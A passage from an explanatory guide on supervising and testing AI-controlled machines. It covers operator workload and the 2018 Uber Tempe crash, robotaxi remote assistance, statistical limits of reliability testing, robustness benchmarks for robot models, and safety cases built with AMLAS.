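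| Helps on request, for example when a driverless car meets a closed road | The car's question and its surroundings | As long as the car can safely wait | To answer, or to tell the car to stay where it is | Understanding an unfamiliar scene quickly |
| Audits afterwards | Full records of what the AI measured and did | Hours or days | To tighten limits or withdraw the AI | Finding patterns in errors |

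Approval takes a lot of time, though it looks like the strictest of these. If a robot makes 500 decisions in an eight-hour shift, the approver has 58 seconds for each. At 30 seconds each, proper checks would take more than four hours of the shift. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an error will come up only once every two shifts on average, and the approver may stop looking carefully. Showing the reason for a decision can help, as it did for the workers at the Siemens plant.

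Auditing takes less work because the auditor can check only a sample. Someone who checks 50 of the 500 decisions would find an error about once in 20 shifts. That is too slow to prevent an injury, but it may reveal a recurring fault, such as one caused by glare at the same time every afternoon.

### What automation leaves people to do

Designers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and the operator now gets less practice for them.

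Yokogawa's AI took over a distillation column from experienced operators. According to Bainbridge, a practised operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the AI for a year may become inexperienced again, and someone hired after it arrived may never have had the skill. When the AI hands back control, something is probably wrong with the column, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

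The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. A person who has to respond quickly to an alarm hasn't had that preparation.

Monitoring an automated system without controlling it is also hard. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour and the temperature stays on target. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise.

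Experiments mostly support this argument. The main summary is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, chosen by criteria that Jamieson and Skraaning call reasonable. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. +1 would mean that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

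| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy people felt their workload was | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped during normal operation but hurt when the automation failed, though the workload result was on the border of statistical significance. The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among six experiments that included this change, more automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two of them.

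These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. Most participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what people will do in a complex plant. The results are still a reason to leave some decisions to operators who are expected to take over in an emergency.

Newer research on drivers is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes other studies that disagree about whether supervising a partly automated car gives drivers an unsuitable mental workload or about the same workload as driving does. In some of them, drivers looked away from the road much more often, as operators in the 2026 cooker-hood trial looked less at the product.

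### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 70 km/h. Uber intended the software to drive unsupervised eventually, but during testing the company relied on an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

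| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| −5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| −5.2 to −2.6 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| −1.5 | Herzberg is partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her |
| −1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back emergency braking for one second |
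| About −1 | The operator looks up |
| −0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans to slow down gradually |
| −0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h |
| 0.7 | The operator brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement, so it couldn't predict that she would keep crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though operators regularly encountered and trained for them.

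Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over, but she got no alert that the software was delaying braking. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

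The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. This avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a crash dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

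According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

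The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing one. A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. These reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from this trip while the car was moving would have had a 98% chance of seeing the operator look down at least once. Auditing could have corrected her supervision of the car, because a review of her earlier trips might have shown the same habit.

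Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, so the company gave that job to the person watching the road. A second person might have noticed both Herzberg and the phone. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations did the work of a safety manager without experience in safety management.

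When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It removed the one-second delay and limited the car to 40 km/h. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

### Checking whether a person has time to act

Suppose a robot arm will hit somebody two seconds after a warning sounds. The operator takes one second to notice the warning, one to decide what to do and one to press the stop button, so the arm hits the person a second before the operator can stop it. The plant can't count the operator as protection, even if the operator is well trained and paying attention.

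The arm also needs time to stop. If it takes another 0.4 seconds, the warning has to come at least

1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 3.4 seconds

before the impact. Running the arm at half speed would give the operator four seconds instead of two if the arm had to cover the same distance, but that leaves a margin of only 0.6 seconds. An automatic stop would be better, because it removes the operator's three seconds from the calculation.

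People's response times vary, so a plant should base this calculation on slow responses. If half of responses take longer than three seconds, a system that allows exactly three will fail half the time. In Tempe, the operator had taken three seconds to take control after a different alert about 19 minutes before the crash. If she had needed three seconds again, Volvo's warning 2.5 seconds before impact would have come too late, but its automatic braking at 1.4 seconds didn't depend on her response.

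The same check can change a hazard analysis. The batch reactor's analysis assumed that an operator who hears an alarm prevents nine out of ten accidents. But at its fastest rate of warming, the batch goes from 35 to 40 °C in only 25 seconds. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable when a process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If the alarm gives only 25 seconds, the plant should leave the operator out of the calculation. Without an automatic shutdown, the vessel would then burst 0.02 times a year, the same rate as when the alarm shared the AI's thermometer. To meet the company's target, the shutdown could fail no more than 5 times in 10,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band. The original calculation required only SIL 2.

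Bainbridge says failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. In her view, if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles mostly use people to help on request. When a car can't work out how to pass a road closure, it sends a question to a remote agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents give advice, which the car's software can use or ignore, and that they don't continuously watch the cars or drive them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

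As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio doesn't show how busy an agent is, because some of the cars are parked and most of the others need no help at a given moment. Workload also depends on how often cars request help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all of them refused to provide it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

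Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If one ride in ten needed a minute of help, four agents could handle the requests if they were evenly spread. But many cars can meet the same problem at once. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights, for example, 300 cars might ask for help together. With 70 free agents and one minute per answer, the last 20 cars would wait four minutes, or 12 minutes if each answer took three. A company has to plan for the worst hour, for example by keeping agents in reserve and answering cars stuck in intersections first.

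A car also needs somewhere safe to wait. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach an agent in time. This works for one car on a quiet street, but 300 cars pulling over in the same district could block an ambulance.

Network delay matters much more when a remote agent is driving a car than when the agent is answering a question from it. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. An agent abroad therefore sees a scene a quarter of a second late, and the answer takes as long to return. That makes little difference to a question about a closed road, since the agent will take longer than that to think. But Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at that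 speed travels 1.3 metres, can make remote driving dangerous.

All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office points to a case in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Software can reject bad advice only if it can detect that the advice is wrong, which is difficult because it usually requests help in situations it can't resolve. This protection works best when following the advice would break a limit the software can check independently, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle.

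Senator Markey's office is critical of the industry, but its findings come largely from the companies' own answers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the office found no federal standards for remote assistance and that Markey asked safety officials to investigate. About half of Waymo's remote agents work abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. An American licence matters more for judging whether a car may legally pass a school bus than for describing an obstacle.

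### Rules for alarms, workload, practice and stopping

An alarm should tell a person to do something, and there should be enough time to do it. If each alarm takes five minutes to deal with, an operator can handle at most 12 an hour and will have no time for anything else. The plant should therefore combine alarms that have the same cause and put routine information on a screen. A few more rules follow from the problems described above:

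- Use sound for rare events, because people can't watch for them reliably.
- Sound an alarm as soon as the software delays or blocks a protective action.
- Warn the operator when the AI is working unusually hard to keep a reading normal, as with the clogged cooling pipe.
- Monitor the alarm system separately, since nobody will notice its silence.

Giving a supervisor too little work can be as bad as giving them too much. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association, recommends giving people something to think about at all times without making them do several things at once. For a person who only watches, the half-hour limit on attention is a sensible starting point for deciding how often to change tasks. Uber let its operators drive for up to 4.5 hours before a compulsory break, and later limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. Both limits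 are far longer than anyone can watch effectively when little is happening.

One person can supervise several machines if the machines can wait safely for help. Suppose ten robots each need help for three minutes an hour, at random times. When one robot needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. If the robots stop and wait, the factory loses some production. If they need an immediate response to avoid hurting somebody, one supervisor isn't enough.

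Operators also need regular practice at the job the AI normally does. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't practical, training on a simulator. If a plant has five crews and the AI hands back control four times a year, the average crew will deal with less than one real takeover a year. A simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Training should include faults the operators haven't seen before, because written procedures can't cover every fault. Making the real AI fail on purpose to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it.

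Anyone supervising the AI must be able to stop it without being punished, even if the stop turns out to have been unnecessary. A month before the Tempe crash, Uber reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. A plant needs a similar written rule to protect operators who stop a machine that seems to be behaving strangely, and should give the rule directly to them.

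Output bonuses can undermine such a rule. At the motor factory, a ten-minute stop would mean about three and a half fewer motors, so an operator whose bonus depended on output would have a reason to wait and see whether the problem went away. The plant should leave such stops out of the bonus calculation and record the reason for each one. If a crew never stops the AI, managers should check whether the AI has been working well or whether people are afraid to press the button.

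## Working out what testing can prove

A month without a dangerous error could mean that an AI is very reliable, or that the plant hasn't run it long enough to see an error. A successful test proves more when the AI had more chances to fail and the test more closely resembled real work. A plant needs both quick tests, which can cover thousands of situations but leave out parts of the real machine, and tests on the real machine, which leave out much less but are too slow to cover many situations.

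### The order of tests

The table shows a sensible order for testing a warehouse vehicle whose AI has to detect people. The cheapest tests come first, so the plant finds the obvious faults before it risks any equipment.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | There are no pictures of people kneeling | Whether the model has learned from the pictures it has |
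| Test the model on new pictures | The model often fails to detect kneeling people | Whether the vehicle stops in time |
| Simulate the whole vehicle | Collisions in thousands of layouts, including some with failed sensors | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Connect the real controller to the simulator | Delays between detecting a person and ordering the brakes | Real glare, worn brakes and wet floors |
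| Drive on a closed site with dummies | Real stopping distances | Situations nobody thought to set up |
| Run beside the existing process without control | Unexpected situations during real shifts | What would have happened if the vehicle had obeyed the AI |

The data check should start from the hazard analysis. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for checking whether the data include each hazard, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough examples. It also calls for checking whether the model gives the same answer for inputs that a person would group together. If the hazard is a technician kneeling beside a shelf, the plant needs pictures of kneeling people in different clothes, at different distances and in poor light.

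An overall score can hide failures in rare conditions, so the plant should score the pictures of kneeling people separately. Scores are also too high when the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures, as neighbouring frames of one video are. The technical report suggests that separate teams, or even separate organisations, handle training and testing.

Each test also needs a known right answer. A simulator provides this automatically, because it placed the simulated person in the aisle. People have to label real pictures, or engineers can compare the model's answers with those of another system. This comparison is weak if both systems learned from the same data.

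In the last test, the AI receives live readings and its proposals are recorded, but people or the old controller still run the machine. This is the safest way to expose an AI to real work, but it can't show how the AI's errors build up. Suppose the AI proposes running a batch reactor at 37 °C and the operator keeps it at 35 °C. The next readings come from a batch at 35 °C, so the test doesn't show how the AI would have handled a batch at 37 °C.

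### The rule of three

Suppose an AI fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

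*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 trials without a failure. The 3.7% given earlier for 100 reviewed programs comes from a slightly more cautious formula.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. A plant needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that a machine has fewer than one per million hours, which is the upper limit for SIL 2. That is 342 years on one machine, or a year on 342 identical machines doing similar work.

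A five-hour trial without an injury, about the length of the motor-soldering trial, gives an upper limit of 3/5 = 0.6 injuries an hour, or nearly five in an eight-hour shift. Anyone would expect a robot cell to be safer than that because of its design, but the trial is too short to show it. Showing a rate below one injury per 40,000 hours would take 120,000 injury-free hours, or nearly 14 years of continuous running.

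The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. The soldering robot failed in 2 of 324 operations, or 0.6%, so its true failure rate could be as high as 1.9%.

The rule is easy to misuse because trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a team puts a dummy in ten places and drives towards each one 30 times. If the network gives the same output whenever the dummy is in the same place, the team has run about ten independent trials, not 300, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

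After a model is retrained, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. A plant that retrains every three months gets about 2,190 hours from each machine before the count starts again. Even with 100 machines and no failures, it could show only that any one version fails less than once per 73,000 hours.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than this, with 95% confidence, is

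ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, so a good car would probably fail. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the fleet's death rate equalled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, by which time 96 people would have died.

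Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives just under 4 million miles. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still have a rare fault that kills people, so the injury figure can't replace the one for deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because companies can build more than 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all. That decision has already been made by the time 100,000 cars are on public roads. Jones's calculation is still useful for checking a system after its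 release, when miles accumulate quickly.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before anyone used neural networks to drive cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They then examined three ways of shortening the test.

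One way to estimate a program's reliability is to fix each fault as it appears and predict the final reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough for flight after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The method suits neural networks even less, because training data added to correct one weakness can change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

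Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, which then vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the vote fails only when two versions are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1 in 100. When researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Three networks trained on the same pictures would probably have more in common than those programs did.

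Running the tests faster than real time works better, but only for slow systems. The reactor AI chooses a temperature every five minutes, so it makes 12 million decisions in a million hours. By the rule of three, a plant would need 36 million simulated decisions without a dangerous one. At a tenth of a second each, that would take about 42 days on one computer. For a flight controller that makes ten decisions a second, tests at that speed would run no faster than real time.

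The 42 days depend on a simulator with inputs as varied as the plant's and an automatic check that each temperature was safe. The plant could use the rule against temperatures below 30 °C during the acid feed for part of this check, but whether some temperatures are dangerous depends on the state of the batch, which the simulator may get wrong.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measuring reliability won't be practical for every program but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. He warns that where it is possible, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because a factory can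 use testing to show no more than one failure in 1,000 hours, but not one in 100 million hours.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three treats a carefully designed controller the same as an unknown one. Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, the confidence engineers can justify before the test, and update it with the results. Strigini considers this more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions.

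Suppose design reviews and earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a robot has no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The plant wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. A conservative calculation fills in what the engineers don't know in the least helpful way. It puts the good 90% at exactly one failure in 10 million hours, and the other 10% just above one in a million, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *t* million hours without a failure, the confidence is

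0.9e^(−0.1*t*) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.1*t*) + 0.1e^(−*t*)).

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours instead of 3 million. The saving depends heavily on the prior.

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |

Even with a good prior, a short test adds almost nothing to confidence. A year of failure-free running on one robot would raise it from 90% to 90.07%. Strigini and Littlewood found the same for airliners in 1993. The flying done before certification barely added to people's existing confidence that there would be no more than one accident in a billion hours.

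A prior that is too optimistic leaves the plant seriously overconfident. If only 50% confidence was justified before the test, 830,000 failure-free hours would raise it to 68%, while the plant believed it had reached 95%. This is a particular problem for a neural network, because engineers may have little besides earlier test results to support a prior. They also can't count the same results in both the prior and the test.

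The calculation assumes that the robot and its work don't change, which Strigini accepts is normally untrue. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is too optimistic. He and his colleagues have since extended the method to allow for changes in a car or in how people use it, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Choosing the situations to simulate

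Most of a warehouse vehicle's trips are uneventful, so simulating ordinary trips mostly wastes computing time. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several ways to choose more useful trips. Engineers can pick values at random within realistic limits, follow the pattern of real use, concentrate on the situations that the hazard analysis found most dangerous, or look for extreme cases that stress the system.

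Concentrating tests on dangerous situations finds more failures, but the failure rate in the test is then a poor guide to the rate in normal work. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, in which they make a rare event more common in the simulator and give each resulting accident a smaller weight.

Suppose someone steps out in front of the vehicle once in 10,000 trips, and the vehicle hits the person in 1 of every 100 such cases. The accident rate is then one in a million trips. Engineers would have to simulate about 96 million ordinary trips to see the 96 accidents needed to estimate that rate to within 20%.

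They could instead make somebody step out on every second trip. The simulated vehicle would then have an accident about once in 200 trips, and 96 accidents would take only 19,200 trips. Because stepping out is now 5,000 times more common than in reality, each accident counts as 1/5,000 of an accident:

1/200 × 1/5,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The estimate is the same, with 5,000 times fewer trips. But the method works only if engineers have chosen the right event. If the vehicle also hits a shelf once in a million trips when nobody steps out, the true accident rate is two in a million. The 9,600 trips on which nobody steps out have only about a 1% chance of including such a collision, so the engineers would probably report one in a million, half the true rate, without noticing the error.

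Simulating more trips makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by an inaccurate simulator. For example, a simulator might assume that people step out in front of the vehicle once in 10,000 trips and that the vehicle hits 1 in 100 of them. If people really step out once in 1,000 trips, the true accident rate from this cause is ten times the estimate. If the real vehicle hits 5 in 100 because its pictures are less clear than the simulated ones, the true rate is five times the estimate. With both mistakes, it is 50 times the estimate.

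Real tests can catch the simulator's larger errors. If the simulator predicts about three collisions in 300 runs with a dummy on a closed site, and the runs produce 15, it is clearly wrong. But 300 runs couldn't distinguish a collision rate of 1% from one of 1.5%, because the expected numbers of collisions, 3 and 4.5, are too close. The plant should also use recordings of ordinary shifts to measure how often people step out.

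The Bureau of Indian Standards advises testing a simulator only for the conditions in which the AI will run. If a warehouse closes at night, for example, nobody has to check that the simulated cameras behave correctly in the dark. If the warehouse later adds a night shift, the old simulations no longer cover all of its work.

### Robot models in changed conditions

General robot models, which follow written instructions, show how much a test result can depend on conditions. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The best models now complete nearly all the tasks, so several teams have tried changing the conditions while keeping the tasks the same.

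*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances, including blurred images, hidden objects, delayed commands and misleading extra instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks aren't industrial despite its name, tested six models with changes to the camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and layout, and separately with reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports testing one model on 10,030 changed versions of the tasks.

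Other teams used real robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes tests with cameras in positions absent from the training data. In *Augmentron* (2026), the team added irrelevant objects to the scene or replaced a wooden work surface with reflective steel. The table gives results for a standard model from the camera study and for one of the *Augmentron* training methods.

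| Test | Robot | Success in ordinary conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all disturbances | Simulated | 79% to 97% | 40% to 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, everything except wording | Simulated | 96.5% to 98.1% | 70.7% to 85.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, reworded instructions | Simulated | 96.5% to 98.1% | 51.2% to 82.2% |
| *RoboSeed*, all changes | Simulated | 96.8% | 80.0% |
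| *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, new camera positions | Real | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| *Augmentron*, extra objects | Real | 76.7% | 45.3% |
| *Augmentron*, steel surface | Real | 76.7% | 67.3% |

In Wang and colleagues' test, a high score in ordinary conditions was a poor guide to performance in changed ones. The model with the best ordinary score, 98.1%, fell to 73.9% when conditions other than wording changed, while the model with the lowest ordinary score did best. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and only three of the six results fully met the team's standard for strict comparison. But a buyer can't choose between these models on a difference of one or two points in the ordinary score.

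The type of change mattered too. On average, Wang and colleagues' models succeeded 95.4% of the time under new lighting, but only 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% with changes to the robot. *RoboSeed* shows a similar pattern. New camera positions cut the real robot's success at taking headphones off a stand from 25 attempts in 30 to 5 in 30. Knocking a camera bracket out of line could therefore cause more failures than breaking a lamp.

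The good results for lighting may not carry over to a factory. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested real robots under coloured lights, and every model did notably worse on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks. Reflections also caused problems at the cooker-hood factory. Simulated lighting changes may be milder than these, or may matter less when a task doesn't depend on colour.

Some failures are sudden. In Chen and colleagues' test, two models kept less than 2% of their normal success when the instructions included the mildest distracting text, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73%. One leading model kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur, 36% under moderate blur and almost none under the strongest blur. A plant that tested only mild blur would have no warning of the near-total failure at the strongest setting.

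A small drop in performance when instructions are reworded can also be a bad sign. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models may rely on the instruction less than expected and take cues from the scene instead. A model that ignores its instructions will do equally well however they are phrased, but it may fetch the red box when asked for the blue one. Testers should therefore include instructions that change the task as well as ones that only reword it.

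Better training helps robots work in changed conditions. A method in the camera study raised success with new camera positions from 53.3% to 74.4%, with almost no loss in familiar ones. *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9% success on a real robot with changed lighting, backgrounds and object positions, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, the general model that did poorly at the motor factory. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), a robot surrounded by 5 to 20 irrelevant objects succeeded on 78% of trained tasks and 68% of new ones. These figures come from developers testing their own methods, and even in the best result, nearly one attempt in five failed.

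Physical tests are often too small for confident comparisons. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that one older type of controller succeeded in 18% of attempts in familiar conditions and 8% in changed ones. That is about 9 successes in 50 attempts and 3 in 40, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these percentages is a rate of dangerous failure. Most failed attempts probably leave an object in the wrong place, and a robot could still hit somebody during a successful one. Wang and colleagues warn against using their results to justify letting physical robots work unsupervised, because the tests don't account for how hard a robot hits things or whether people are nearby. A plant can use the studies to decide what to vary in its own tests, starting with camera position.

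### Testing the envelope first

A plant has much less to prove about the AI if a simple safety envelope can stop its dangerous commands. Suppose a warehouse vehicle may have no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. With the AI alone, this would take the 342 years calculated earlier. The plant could instead add a separate scanner and braking system, then test the two parts separately:

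- 3,000 emergency stops without a failure show that the envelope fails less than once in 1,000 demands. At one stop a minute, this takes 50 hours.
- 3,000 hours without a dangerous command show that the AI gives fewer than one per 1,000 hours. This takes 125 days on one vehicle, or less than two weeks on ten.

Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. We can be only about 90% confident that both limits hold, but testing for 3,700 stops and 3,700 hours would restore the 95%. The test also allows for some mistakes by the AI. If the AI gives one dangerous command, the scanner should stop the vehicle before anyone is hurt, and the plant can extend the test to account for the error.

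Each test of the envelope can also reveal more. The Bureau of Indian Standards text contrasts a safety stop, which engineers can repeat on site until they know its measurements stay within a limit, with a network that detects people, which needs a large set of test pictures. Measuring a stopping distance tells engineers more than checking whether the network got a picture right or wrong. If 30 stops all measure between 0.72 and 0.78 metres, they have good reason to think the next one in the same conditions will be shorter than a metre.

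Multiplying the limits assumes that the two parts don't fail together, so engineers should repeat the emergency stop tests in the conditions where the AI makes most of its mistakes, such as on a wet floor with strong reflections.

Some errors, such as delivering acid instead of water, stay within the envelope's limits. Guarding against them still requires testing the AI itself or adding another simple check, such as a barcode reader that keeps the valve shut unless the right drum is in place.

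## Approving, releasing and updating the system

Before a machine starts work, engineers use a safety case to connect its test results to a particular use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is needed because good test results for every part can still leave it unclear whether the whole machine is safe enough.

### A safety case for one robot arm

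Suppose an AI chooses the movements of a robot arm that packs boxes in an unfenced cell, and a separate scanner stops the arm when somebody comes too close. The plant claims that the arm will stop before anyone walking towards it can reach it. Its engineers split this claim into four smaller ones that they can check directly, using the distances calculated earlier for a person approaching a robot.

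| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone who comes within 1.19 metres | Walking tests from every side of the cell | Nobody gets under or over the scanner's beam |
| The arm stops within 0.4 seconds | Measured stops at full speed with the heaviest box | Nobody gives the arm a heavier box |
| 1.19 metres is far enough | The separation-distance calculation | People approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second |
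| The AI can't delay or cancel the stop | Wiring diagrams, and tests in which the AI keeps sending commands during a stop | Nobody rewires the cell without a new review |

If all four are true, the main claim follows, however badly the AI chooses its movements. But that claim covers only a person walking up to the arm. A box flying out of the gripper and a technician already inside the cell when the arm starts each need a separate claim.

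The assumptions show which changes would make the argument wrong. If heavier boxes increase the arm's braking time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance rises from 1.19 to 1.61 metres. The scanner would still pass its own tests, but it would stop the arm too late. The person who orders the heavier boxes may know nothing about braking, so the weight limit belongs in the production instructions as well as the safety case.

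The first claim becomes much harder to support if a neural network replaces the scanner, as at the motor-soldering cell. Researchers at the University of York wrote AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this part of the argument. It has six stages:

1. Define the network's job in the machine and the hazards it has to help prevent.
2. Turn that job into measurable requirements, such as detecting a kneeling person at three metres.
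3. Collect data that match the requirements, and explain any gaps.
4. Train the model, and record why the team chose it over the alternatives.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers haven't used.
6. Install the model and check that it still meets the requirements with the machine's own cameras and delays.

Each stage produces part of the safety case, and a problem can send the team back to an earlier stage. The number of kneeling people the network is allowed to miss has to come from the hazard analysis, because AMLAS doesn't specify it.

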